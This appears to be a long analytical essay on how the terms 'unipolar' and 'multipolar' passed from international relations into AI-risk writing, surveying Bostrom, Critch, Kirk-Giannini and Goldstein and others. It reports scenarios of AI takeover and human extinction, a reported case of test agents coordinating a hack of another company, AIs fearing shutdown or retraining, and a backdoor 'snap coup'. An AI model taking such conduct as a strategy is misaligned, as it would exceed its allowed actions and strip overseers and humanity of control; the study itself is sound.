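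Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replied that Alexander seemed to assume people were completely selfish, and that niceness could win if they were only 95 percent selfish. A little unselfishness can indeed make a big difference when people meet repeatedly, because a few people willing to punish cheats, even when doing so hurts them, can leave anyone who cheats worse off. It helps less on the rats' island, where the unselfish have fewer surviving descendants.

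In 2026, Goedecke's *Help peer* applied the trap to AI agents. He agreed with Alexander that the only long-term way out is to become unipolar, but he doubted that today's kind of AI could become so. The hardware that trains a large language model can run thousands of copies of it, so there will never be only one. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with perhaps a million copies at work. Goedecke called this future multipolar, although one company could own all the copies.

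Goedecke thought copies could escape the trap if they shared an identity and couldn't imagine having separate goals. As evidence that current copies don't, he described an incident that May in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated a hack of another company. One agent reasoned that helping another wouldn't benefit its own task, but that the group might find a method they could all use. He took this to show that the agent cooperates when it expects to gain. One agent's reasoning is weak evidence about copies in general. The agents also cooperated without a ruler, which counts somewhat against the claim that only a single power can escape these traps.

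Goedecke added that dictatorships are multipolar too, because a dictator depends on generals and cronies. The loyal copies that Bostrom imagined for an army might end that dependence, but only if they stayed loyal, and Goedecke doubted they would.

### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person, company or machine being the cause. He used "multipolar" for scenarios with multiple AI-enabled "superpowers". The actors in his main story are companies, although his explanation sounds like the diplomatic sense of the word.

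The scenario begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing technology firms use it to build management assistants, which analyze a company's cash flows, work and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can manage their staff directly. Companies that make little use of it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.

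The most automated companies make the fastest deals, and they begin to trade with one another. Together they cover materials, property, construction and utilities, and some have robots that can build almost anything. They now form a "production web" that can operate without outside companies. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers get generous retirement packages.

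Goods become plentiful and very cheap. The companies stop using human-run banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the records they need to follow what is going on. The courts don't help, because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Each company roughly tries to maximize production, but its true objective is encoded in a large network of trained parameters that nobody can read.

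People eventually realize that these objectives don't include human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and daily life depends on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until the last people die.

Critch changed the details to show how little they matter. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up with the companies. Regulators demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules until stricter countries give in. Humanity dies out each time. Critch called this pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning it tends toward the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His harmless example was a group walking to a restaurant, where different people lead at different times and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins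 the others.

If the process is this robust, making one company's AI safe won't stop it, because other companies will take over that company's role. Critch wanted researchers to work on both the goals of individual systems and the competitive pressure between them. He compared his idea to Alexander's and wrote that *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't directly mention AI. Superintelligence is, however, central to the essay's later sections. Alexander's remedy was for one power to end the competition, while Critch wanted more cooperative ways for many powers to interact.

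Critch's story depends on misaligned AI more than its emphasis on competition suggests. Suppose one company's AI does what its human shareholders want. That company can join the same trades, grow just as fast, and use its wealth to protect air and water. If most of the companies were like this, people would own a very productive economy and could prevent the ending. Competition would still be dangerous if protecting the air slowed a company's growth, or if the damage became irreversible before anyone could afford to stop it, but the outcome would then depend on how much protection costs, which the story doesn't specify.

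Critch also told a story about two countries that each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons and retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Adding people to the process doesn't help if they are ordered to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. A scholar of great powers would call the world of these two countries bipolar. In the fastest version of the production web, three automated organizations agree to divide the Earth into sectors, and each fortifies its own against the others. These organizations behave much more like great powers than do the companies in the first version, which compete for business under laws that no longer restrain them.

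### Losing values without losing a war

In Critch's scenario, companies destroy the things people need to live. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considered a wider possibility, an "evolutionary future", in which people or their successors may survive but competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming could feed more people from the same area of land. Farmers therefore tended to win fights over land, and hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Early humans never decided collectively between the two ways of life, and nobody could have enforced such a decision.

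Competition could produce a similar result in the future in two ways. It could settle into a fixed pattern once technology stops advancing, because no new invention would change which practices win. It could also change what the competitors want, as in Bostrom's argument from evolution. Digital minds might, for example, become more committed to work or more afraid of doing badly. If their descendants later ended the competition and chose a future, they would choose it with values that competition had already altered.

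Many inefficient customs survive today because people have far more than they need to live and can tolerate some inefficiency. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Technology also changes too quickly for selection to find the institutions that compete best under any one set of conditions. If progress slowed and populations grew until most people were poor, competition would have more time to work and people would have less to spare.

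Assadi listed three conditions that could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Separate powers could agree not to use them, if the agreement were strong enough. Or defense could become so much easier than attack that each society could ignore what its rivals were doing. The third condition would block the weakest step in Bostrom's argument, the inference that slower growth leads to defeat. The paper also uses "multipolar" in a more hopeful sense than Alexander does. In a footnote, it contrasts "top-down" coordination with the "multipolar" kind, in which many powers reach an agreement themselves.

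If an evolutionary future is certain without a world government, strong agreements or strong defenses, its probability is at least the chance that all three are absent. Suppose someone gives a world government a 30 percent chance, strong agreements a 30 percent chance if there is no world government, and strong defenses a 30 percent chance if there is neither. The chance that all three are absent is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. Each 30 percent chance would have to rise to about 63 percent to bring this below 5 percent. The 34 percent is a lower bound because a world government could exist and still fail to control competition.

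The calculation depends on its premise, and a looser combination might also work. Moderately strong defenses and fairly reliable treaties could together protect a society that neither could protect alone. Assadi's definition also uses "humanity" loosely. Humanity would count as choosing its future even if one group of people set the goals of AI systems that then ran everything and never changed.

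Assadi considered "value erosion" a plausible existential risk but did not claim that an evolutionary future would be bad. Value erosion would occur if competition permanently and drastically reduced what humanity could achieve. Preventing it might be impossible, or might create other serious risks. A world government strong enough to stop all harmful competition could also stop a lot of harmless change.

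### How one machine could defeat the rest

In their paper on the polarity problem, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also base their model on the balance between attack and defense. They assume that at least one AI can plan strategically and seeks power, and ask how likely it is that a single superintelligence will shape the future. They count superintelligences, so the number of countries or companies matters only if it affects how many superintelligences survive.

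The simplest version has two machines that go through takeoff one after the other. The first then prepares an attack that would permanently disable the second, while the second prepares a defense that would make it safe. Let L be the second machine's lag, A the time needed to prepare an attack and D the time needed to prepare a defense. The length of takeoff cancels out, so the clock can start when the leader's takeoff ends. The leader can attack at time A, and the follower is safe from time L + D, so the leader wins if

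A < L + D.

If the lag is 60 days and a defense takes 3, the leader has 63 days to prepare. In one example, the three times vary around averages of 15 days for the lag, 30 for the attack and 3 for the defense, and the leader has about a 0.3 percent chance of winning. If the averages are 60, 6 and 3, the leader is almost certain to win.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally thought that attacks would probably take less time than defenses, and also less time than the usual lag. Either condition is enough for the leader to win. They based the first on research into computer security. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one at random. The chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found is only one in 20. If both sides have the budget to find every flaw, the defender can fix them all, so defense may gain the advantage as budgets grow. Although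 they preferred a multipolar outcome, a unipolar one is more likely in the simplest version of their model.

That version makes strong assumptions. There are only two machines, each knows whether it is ahead, and both take the same time to do each task. The leader always attacks and the follower always defends. An attack either succeeds or fails completely. The machines meet only once and can't bargain.

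The result changes when the machines can choose what to do. If a failed attack has no consequences for the attacker, even a tiny chance of victory makes attacking worthwhile, but the threat of sanctions or retaliation could deter a leader. A machine that doesn't know whether it is first has more reason to defend itself, because an earlier rival might strike while it prepares an attack. A leader is also less likely to defeat all its rivals when it has more of them. If it has an 80 percent chance of defeating each of five rivals, and the contests are independent, it has only a 33 percent chance of defeating them all.

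Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommended making failed attacks worse for the attacker, strengthening defenses and keeping the machines uncertain about their rivals. They also suggested giving the machines goals that left them less to gain from total victory. They were more doubtful about increasing the number of developers, which would probably shorten the lag but would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build such machines at all.

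The advice about uncertainty depends heavily on the assumption that the machines can't bargain. Waltz thought that uncertainty made war more likely, and many political scientists believe that rivals who know each other's strength can often reach a deal without fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledged this in a note, but ruled out bargaining because each machine would have reasons to hide its strength and the leader could break its promises later. But machines that could inspect each other's code might solve both problems, and then secrecy could cause war instead of preventing it. The model also covers only the first encounter. Five machines that survived it might fight again a year later, or form a singleton by treaty.

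### Counting nations

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post about the race to build superintelligence, uses the words to count nations instead. An outcome is unipolar if one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. It is multipolar if no nation has such an advantage through at least the end of this century. The post also has a category for existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or loses control.

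In one of the post's multipolar stories, the nuclear-armed states combine all advanced AI development in a single complex of data centers, with inspections to prevent cheating. They build one superintelligence, which serves all their governments, and its decisions shape the rest of history. The post calls this multipolar because no nation dominates, but Bostrom would probably call it a singleton. Under the other definitions, it could be classified in still other ways, especially if the project runs its AI as a million copies.

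| Source | What it counts | Label for the joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Competitors of any kind | Not multipolar, if it ends the competition |
| Critch | Superpowers with AI | Unclear, because several superpowers share one AI |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | Superintelligences that shape the future | Unipolar |
| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | Nations | Multipolar |
| Goedecke | Running copies of an AI | Multipolar, unless the copies share an identity |

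The post gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project will aim for a unipolar outcome and a one-third chance that it will aim for a multipolar one. It estimates that an attempt at a unipolar outcome would avoid catastrophe a quarter of the time, compared with three-quarters for a multipolar one. Multiplying gives about 17 percent for a unipolar outcome and 25 percent for a multipolar one, which leaves 58 percent for catastrophe. Most of the difference in safety comes from the expectation that a nation racing in secret would neglect safety work. It would be a mistake to read these figures as a comparison between one superintelligence and many, since the joint project has only one.

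Policy writers can also discuss the same possibilities without using "unipolar" or "multipolar", as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* does. The survey sorts expert opinion into three groups. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it easily disable its rivals' defenses and keep control for good. The survey cites Bostrom's 2005 note on the singleton for the claim that such dominance could be permanent. It also cites *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, as a source for this doctrine.

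Believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, whether one system suddenly seizes power or people gradually hand power to many systems. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much of the work people do without giving anyone power over all other countries. They therefore have no reason to think that AI will end the system of separate states, however many great powers it contains.

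The survey mostly treats states as the competitors, but it also explains why counting states may not be enough. Even in a country that wins the race, a handful of people who control the superintelligence could overthrow the government that paid for it. For example, an engineer might add a secret way to take control and use it in what the survey calls a "snap coup".

The three beliefs could also cause conflict between countries that hold different ones. A government that expects the winner to dominate everyone may take extreme measures to stop a rival. A rival that sees AI as an ordinary industry will regard those measures as unprovoked aggression. Hanson warned of a similar danger in 2008 when he wrote about total war, although here only one side needs to believe that the war has begun.

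Deterrence might also keep any nation from winning. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes a story in which the leading countries reach "mutually assured AI malfunction", an idea from *Superintelligence Strategy*. Each country threatens to sabotage the others' AI projects if they try to dominate. This keeps the countries similarly powerful until they agree on a treaty that trustworthy superintelligences enforce. The post calls the whole sequence multipolar, but the last stage could be a singleton by Bostrom's definition if the superintelligences' enforcement powers were broad enough.

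### Would a pause lead to a singleton?

In 2025 Yudkowsky debated the computer scientist Mark Miller for four hours about how to deal with superintelligence. Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller* says that both wanted AI to benefit humanity without threatening its existence. Yudkowsky warned of catastrophe if nobody could control advanced AI, while Miller wanted to spread power widely and preserve human institutions. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Yudkowsky called for an international treaty banning the building of superintelligence. Miller argued that such a pause would make a superintelligent singleton more likely, and he saw that as the greatest danger.

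A ban could have the effect Miller claims if most developers obeyed it but a secret project did not, because that project could be left without competitors. If everyone obeyed, there would be no superintelligence at all. Suppose ten developers are within a few months of one another, and nine stop while the tenth continues in secret for three years. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the lag between the leader and the others grows from months to years, which makes it much easier for the leader to win. An authority that enforced the ban could also become the singleton if it later built superintelligence itself.

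Yudkowsky doesn't think keeping several developers in the race would solve the problem, because he doesn't expect people to be able to control what any of them builds. He had also warned in 2008 that two rival superintelligences might agree to divide the world between themselves and exclude people. Neither would have a reason to include people unless they had something to offer. The debate returned several times to coalitions, the exclusion of humans and what gives a weaker party bargaining power.

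In 2008 Yudkowsky defended only singletons with the right goals, which is consistent with his now wanting to stop everyone from building one. A treaty that only banned superintelligence wouldn't create a singleton by Bostrom's 2005 definition, because its enforcers wouldn't control taxes, territory or most other matters.

Miller and Yudkowsky also discussed computer security, which matters a great deal if many AIs are to coexist. One example was seL4, the core of an operating system, whose designers proved mathematically that its code does what they specified. Such systems could make attacks harder and help prevent one AI from taking over the others' computers. But they also discussed Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly reads one part of a memory chip until values in neighboring parts change. A proof about software doesn't protect a computer whose hardware breaks the proof's assumptions,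 and it doesn't stop an AI from persuading the people who run the computer.

Miller's fear becomes more serious the longer a secret project can continue. If inspectors found every violation within a week, a cheat would gain almost no extra lead. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* notes that after a defector reported illegal Soviet work on biological weapons, two years passed before foreign governments carried out inspections. Large data centers are easier to find than biological laboratories, but a ban might have to last for decades, and better algorithms would let a hidden project use fewer computers each year.

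## What changed when polarity moved from states to AI

Waltz's and his critics' reasons for thinking that the number of great powers affects war depended on what states are like. Whether those reasons still apply to AI depends on what a writer counts, what keeps the agents separate, what the writer means by "stable", and what evidence the writer has.

| Case | What it counts | What keeps the agents separate | What "stable" means | Evidence |
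|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity theory | Great powers | Anarchy: each state keeps its own government and army | No major war, durability or both, depending on the author | Wars and national strength since 1816 |
| Bostrom's 2005 note | Decision-making agencies at the highest level | Nothing, once a singleton exists | Durability | The growth of political units, and expected technologies |
| Hanson's em economy | Competing ems, clans and firms | Property, contracts and loyalty to a clan | Durability, mainly of property rights | Economic theory and past growth rates |
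| Hanson–Yudkowsky debate | AI projects that might get far ahead | Secrecy and incompatible designs, if these are strong enough | No fixed meaning; the dispute is about whether a lead grows or shrinks | Past jumps in growth, human evolution, the history of technology |
| *Superintelligence* | Superintelligent powers | Law in most of chapter 11, armed strength at the end | Durability | Six American–Soviet technology races, the history of horses, economic models |
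| Uses since 2014 | Machines, companies, nations or copies | Defenses, borders or different goals | Usually durability | Stories, simple models and personal estimates |

The biggest change, shown in the last column, is in the evidence. Scholars of great powers had few cases and argued about how to read them, but they could compare real periods with different numbers of powers. Nobody has seen a world with one superintelligence or a world with five, so AI writers rely on models, stories and analogies. The record of wars since 1816 helps them only if AI agents resemble states in the ways that made the number of states matter.

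### One great power or one ruler

In 2009 the United States accounted for 43 percent of the world's military spending and about a fifth of its economic output. In *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth used "unipolar" only for this kind of distribution of resources. They treated influence separately, because even the strongest state may not get the results it wants. Monteiro likewise called a unipolar system anarchical, since other states keep a lot of freedom on the issues they care about most.

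A singleton therefore doesn't belong at the end of a scale that counts great powers down from many to one. Going from two great powers to one removes a rival but leaves other states independent, and a singleton would end that independence. A singleton could also form without any country getting ahead of the rest. If five equally strong countries handed their armies to a common government, anarchy would end even if population and wealth stayed as evenly spread as before.

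A lead in one technology may not be enough for unipolarity. A pole has to excel in every kind of national strength, from population to military power. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but Monteiro didn't count those years as unipolar because the Soviet Union had much stronger land forces in Europe and Asia. By that standard, a country with the only superintelligence could still be one of several great powers until it turned its lead into wealth and weapons.

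International relations scholars already have terms for the change a singleton would bring, from anarchy to hierarchy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, they debate whether such a transformation is possible or desirable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* applies the same terms to AI. A state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy, and a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself become "the hierarch". The term "unipolar" makes this change easy to miss because it suggests that a singleton is just a very strong superpower.

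The unipolar wars Monteiro describes began because some weak states could refuse American demands and chose to. Nobody under a singleton would have that choice for long, so America's recent record is weak evidence of how a singleton would treat people. Someone who fears a singleton could try to preserve other countries' ability to refuse, even if there is only one superintelligence.

Bostrom can fairly answer that he didn't confuse a singleton with unipolarity in 2005. His note called the singleton "much broader and more abstract" than a world government, and it didn't use the word "unipolar". Monteiro wrote that his own definitions were neither right nor wrong, and that readers should judge them by their usefulness. A rough label might be useful enough if a sole superpower would soon become the world's ruler. If a lead in AI let one country easily disarm all the others, that would happen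 within days.

Some scholars of international security doubt that AI will give anyone such a lead. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers how a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most tasks as well as people, might affect conflict between states. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker can't rehearse against the real arsenal and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

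To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all of a rival's 500 warheads, an attacker needs a 99.98 percent chance of destroying each one, if the chances are independent. They wouldn't be independent if the attacker could disable a command system that all the warheads depended on, and a superintelligence would presumably look for that kind of weakness.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, added that even a perfect strategist will often lose to an opponent who acts unpredictably. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a gamble that could have ended with the German army surrounded. AGI might find the best gamble, but that gamble could still fail. Winning a war also doesn't guarantee political control. The United States had plenty of military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the kind of government it wanted in either country.

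*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies to Fearon that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. It compares people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what a superintelligence couldn't do, but it doesn't show that a disarming attack is likely. Weisiger's conclusion about nuclear weapons assumes that hiding them stays easier than finding them. While that holds, a world with one superintelligence could go on for years without becoming a singleton, and the rough label would be misleading throughout.

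### Two rivals and a billion ems

The 1964 dispute was about whether two great powers were more dangerous than several. Most AI writers use "multipolar" for two rivals, for several, and for Hanson's economy of ems. The formula for pairs gives one pair for two rivals and about 500 quadrillion for a billion ems. Deutsch and Singer's argument about divided attention is implausible at that scale if taken literally. It would mean that a billion ems never fight because none could pay much attention to any other, but ems could form clans and cities that fight as units.

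Economists, from whom Waltz took his method, also treat markets with few sellers differently from markets with many. Two airlines that fly the same route watch each other's fares and may avoid cutting their own for fear of a price war. A wheat farmer with a million competitors ignores them individually and accepts the market price. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's two machines are like the airlines, while most of Hanson's ems are like the farmer. Ikenberry and colleagues observed that Waltz often reasoned about a bipolar system as if it had only two actors, and that his deductions become more trustworthy as the power gap between the great powers and everyone else grows. Two superintelligences might meet this condition better than the Cold War superpowers did, but a billion ems don't meet it at all.

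*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses "multipolarity" for a world in which power and risk are spread across many actors with different incentives and skills. It contrasts this with the usual analysis of one adversary against another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count a contest between two machines as multipolar, whereas this paper treats it as the kind of two-sided case that security researchers should look beyond.

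The broad use of "multipolar" has a sensible purpose. It groups together all the cases in which no one can enforce a rule everywhere, whether there are two rivals or a billion ems. Biologists use "invertebrate" in much the same way, for every animal without a backbone, without expecting the word to explain how both worms and octopuses behave.

Scholars of international relations have also complained that their own categories are crude. In a 2016 article, Brooks and Wohlforth argued that polarity encourages people to think that either everything is changing or nothing is. They thought polarity had no category for China, which had risen well above Germany, Japan and Russia but remained far below the United States. They also recalled that in 1989 Waltz had expected the Cold War to last as long as the postwar structure of power, and that nobody then seemed to realize how soon it would end. In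 *Review of Unrest Assured* (2012), Wohlforth wrote that simple models which predict events from anarchy and the distribution of power are unlikely to explain much.

"Multipolar" is good enough for sorting futures by whether anyone is in charge, but it is a poor basis for claims about which futures are safer, because the danger may be quite different with two agents, twenty or a billion. Even Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who prefer multipolar outcomes, found that the number of rivals matters, partly because a leader with more rivals may have to divide its resources among its attacks on them.

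### Agents that can merge, copy themselves or change their aims

States seldom merge, and some mergers don't last. Egypt and Syria, for example, united in 1958 and separated in 1961. Waltz could therefore treat the number of great powers as nearly fixed for decades, and expect weaker states to balance a stronger one by forming alliances.

If AI agents can merge, balancing could lead to the dominance by one power that Waltz expected it to prevent. If three states hold 45, 30 and 25 percent of the world's computing power, the two weaker ones can form an alliance with 55 percent and deter the leader while remaining separate. If the three powers are AIs and the two weaker ones merge, only two agents are left, and the new one is ahead. The old leader also has a reason to attack before the merger is complete. Several rounds of this could produce a singleton. A merger would, however, remove one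 cause of miscalculation that worried Waltz, because nobody would have to guess whether the partners would stay loyal.

Strength is harder to estimate when AI can be copied. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that people can't count AI as easily as planes or missiles, so two sides might each think they would win a war. If an AI can double its copies in an hour, an inspector would learn more by counting the hardware that runs them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar idea, in which governments would control the supply of advanced chips much as they control the materials for nuclear bombs.

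Copying also affects deterrence. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, listed three ways to prevent attacks on AGI projects: making an attack unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, and giving the other side reasons to prefer peace. Backups would make a successful attack less likely. If an AI has ten hidden copies and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each, there is still a 65 percent chance that at least one survives. But backups also make retaliation less frightening, as Bostrom pointed out in 2014, because an attacker with backups could restore itself afterward. Its rivals might have to threaten its hardware or its plans instead. Mueller added that it is hard to retaliate for a cyberattack or sabotage if nobody can tell who was responsible.

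An agent that could change its own aims might be unusually good at reassuring others. A government can sign a treaty, but its successors may break it. An AI might remove its desire for a rival's resources and let the rival inspect the result. This would work only if the rival could understand what it was inspecting and the AI couldn't easily change itself back.

It is also unclear what an AI would fear losing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that an American race to superintelligence would defeat itself. They started from two assumptions that might motivate the race: that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. But a rival that shares these beliefs may risk a war to stop the leader. The argument applies to governments and might also apply to machines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an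 AI Race* points out that arguments about power-seeking AI resemble neorealism, the school of thought that Waltz founded, because power, resources and survival help an agent achieve almost any goal.

Survival may mean something different for an AI than for a state, however. An AI that cares only about its goal might accept deletion if another copy would carry on the work, whereas no government would dissolve its country because a neighbor had the same constitution. But if someone rewrote the AI's goal, the program would keep running and no longer pursue the original one. A threat to retrain it could therefore be more effective than a threat to switch it off.

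Bostrom's abstract definition of a singleton fits AIs better than the term "great power" does. An agency in his sense doesn't need a territory, a fixed population or permanent aims, so we can still ask whether there is only one at the top after two AIs have merged. But because the definition fits every kind of agent, we can't use it to predict how a particular kind will behave. AI writers who expect rivals to balance or deter each other therefore need to say what those rivals can do. Waltz's reasoning may still apply to today's AI developers while they control their machines, because they are companies and governments, which can't copy themselves.

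### A lasting order and a peaceful one

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* counts existential catastrophe among the "stable outcomes" of the race to superintelligence. Human extinction is stable in the sense that it is permanent. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the editors said that contributors generally use "stability" for the absence of conflict between states, but added that AGI could also upset economies and institutions without causing a war.

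Stability can mean that there are no wars or that the system lasts. If a world dictator could prevent every rebellion, the order would be stable in both senses, but people might still prefer an unstable one. A system can also last without being peaceful. The European system of several great powers lasted for centuries and had many wars.

The choice between risking war and risking tyranny also depends on how far ahead someone looks. Suppose a divided world has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic war each year, while a singleton has no wars but a 10 percent chance of being a permanent tyranny. Over ten years, the chance of a war is also about 10 percent. Over a century it is 63 percent, which seems to favor the singleton. But people might rebuild after a war, whereas nobody could end the tyranny, so calling one of these worlds "more stable" doesn't help anyone choose.

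Theorists of world politics have worried about both dangers. In an interview with the political scientist Daniel Deudney, Luis Cabrera described Deudney's book *Bounding Power* as seeking a remedy for the dangers of anarchy and of concentrated power under a world government. Bostrom was aware of both too. AI writers who use "stable" to mean only durable, as he and the later Waltz did, aren't misusing the word, but readers may think it implies approval.

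The word is more confusing in advice about the race itself. Sarah Kreps argued that a faster and more open race might improve stability, because countries would spend less time guessing what their rivals had. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thought speed was the problem, since it leads companies and countries to neglect safety. They may both be right. A fast race could avoid a war between states, and so count as a success by the first meaning, but still end with an AI that nobody controls, which would be a disaster by almost any other standard.

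*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* assumes that the transition will happen in many uneven steps instead of one sudden jump. If so, there may be no lasting arrangement to judge for a long time, and keeping the peace at each step is the more useful aim. But if one step gives somebody permanent control, who takes that step will matter more than whether peace was kept before it.

### How much was borrowed

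AI risk writing borrowed much less directly from polarity theory than the shared words suggest. Bostrom's 2005 note has five references. The closest to international relations is Mark Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology and international security, which Bostrom cited on arms races. He cited Robert Wright's *Nonzero*, a popular book on the history of cooperation, for the trend toward larger political units. He didn't mention Wendt, who had predicted a world state two years earlier. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes world government as returning to the mainstream of international relations at around this time, so the two predictions seem to have developed in parallel. The notes to the relevant chapters of *Superintelligence* don't cite polarity theory either.

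Bostrom may have read scholars he didn't cite, but he didn't need them to find the words "unipolar" and "multipolar", which were common in newspapers and speeches by then. Brooks and Wohlforth found that since 1990, articles about unipolarity have appeared at four times the rate that articles about bipolarity did during the Cold War, and that the presidents of Russia and China use the vocabulary too. AI writers most likely took the words from general use, without the theory of why the number of powers matters.

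Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein did draw on research about conflict. They described their model as a kind of "contest success function", a formula that economists and political scientists use to work out who wins a fight from what each side puts into it. But such a formula is not a theory of how the number of powers affects the chance of a fight.

The clearest borrowing is from the study of nuclear weapons and arms races. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a model of AI races that combines patent races with the security dilemma, in which one side's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* extends the security dilemma to people and machines. People might fear that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, the AI might expect them to shut it down, and each could have a reason to strike first even if both preferred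 to cooperate. Here the features shared with the original situation are explicit, so readers can check whether the comparison holds.

A few writers have also connected AI to the wider theory of anarchy. Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* discussed AI and global hegemony using offensive realism, the theory that great powers seek dominance because they can't be sure what others intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites this work for the idea that a decisive lead could end anarchy. An essay for the Streit Council argued that the technological dangers Bostrom describes aren't really new, and that people should study them using the long tradition of work on anarchy. That tradition would help most with singletons, because it covers in depth why independent powers do or don't accept a common authority.

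### Three developers

Three hypothetical companies have each built a superintelligence. Alder and Birch are American, and Cedar is Chinese. Each runs a million copies of its system and sells the copies' services around the world. Alder finished 20 days before Birch and 90 days before Cedar. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and no higher authority governs them.

Waltz would probably call this world bipolar, because he counted states and would treat the companies as part of their countries' strength. Wohlforth might call it unipolar if the American lead were wide enough. Deutsch and Singer would also start with the states. If the companies broke away from their governments and had their own forces, there would be three pairs of rivals, and each company could give half its attention to each of the other two.

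There is no singleton by Bostrom's 2005 definition, since nobody has the final say. The outcome is multipolar in the terms of his 2014 book, unless Alder has a decisive strategic advantage and uses it. If the companies and both governments created an agency strong enough to overrule them all, Bostrom could call the result a singleton, even though the three companies still existed.

Hanson would ask about the law before he counted anything. Alder and Birch can sue each other in the same courts, but neither can rely on those courts against Cedar. He would expect ideas and customers to move between the companies until Alder's 20 days mattered very little. Yudkowsky would ask how much Alder's system had improved itself in that time. If it had already passed the steepest part of its growth, the contest would be over. If it hadn't, he would worry that the three systems might make a bargain that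 left people out.

Alexander would see a multipolar trap if each company cut its safety testing to keep up with the other two. Critch would say that replacing Alder with a more careful company might change nothing, because the pressure to compete would remain. Goedecke would count three million agents, unless the copies of each system shared an identity.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would also need to know how long an attack and a defense take to prepare. If an attack takes 60 days and a defense takes 30, Birch is safe 50 days after Alder finished, and Cedar is safe after 120. Alder can attack on day 60, too late to disable Birch's system but early enough to disable Cedar's. Alder's and Birch's superintelligences survive, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would call the outcome multipolar. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* would call it unipolar if the American government controlled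 both systems and used them to dominate China. Waltz might still count two great powers as long as China's missiles worked.
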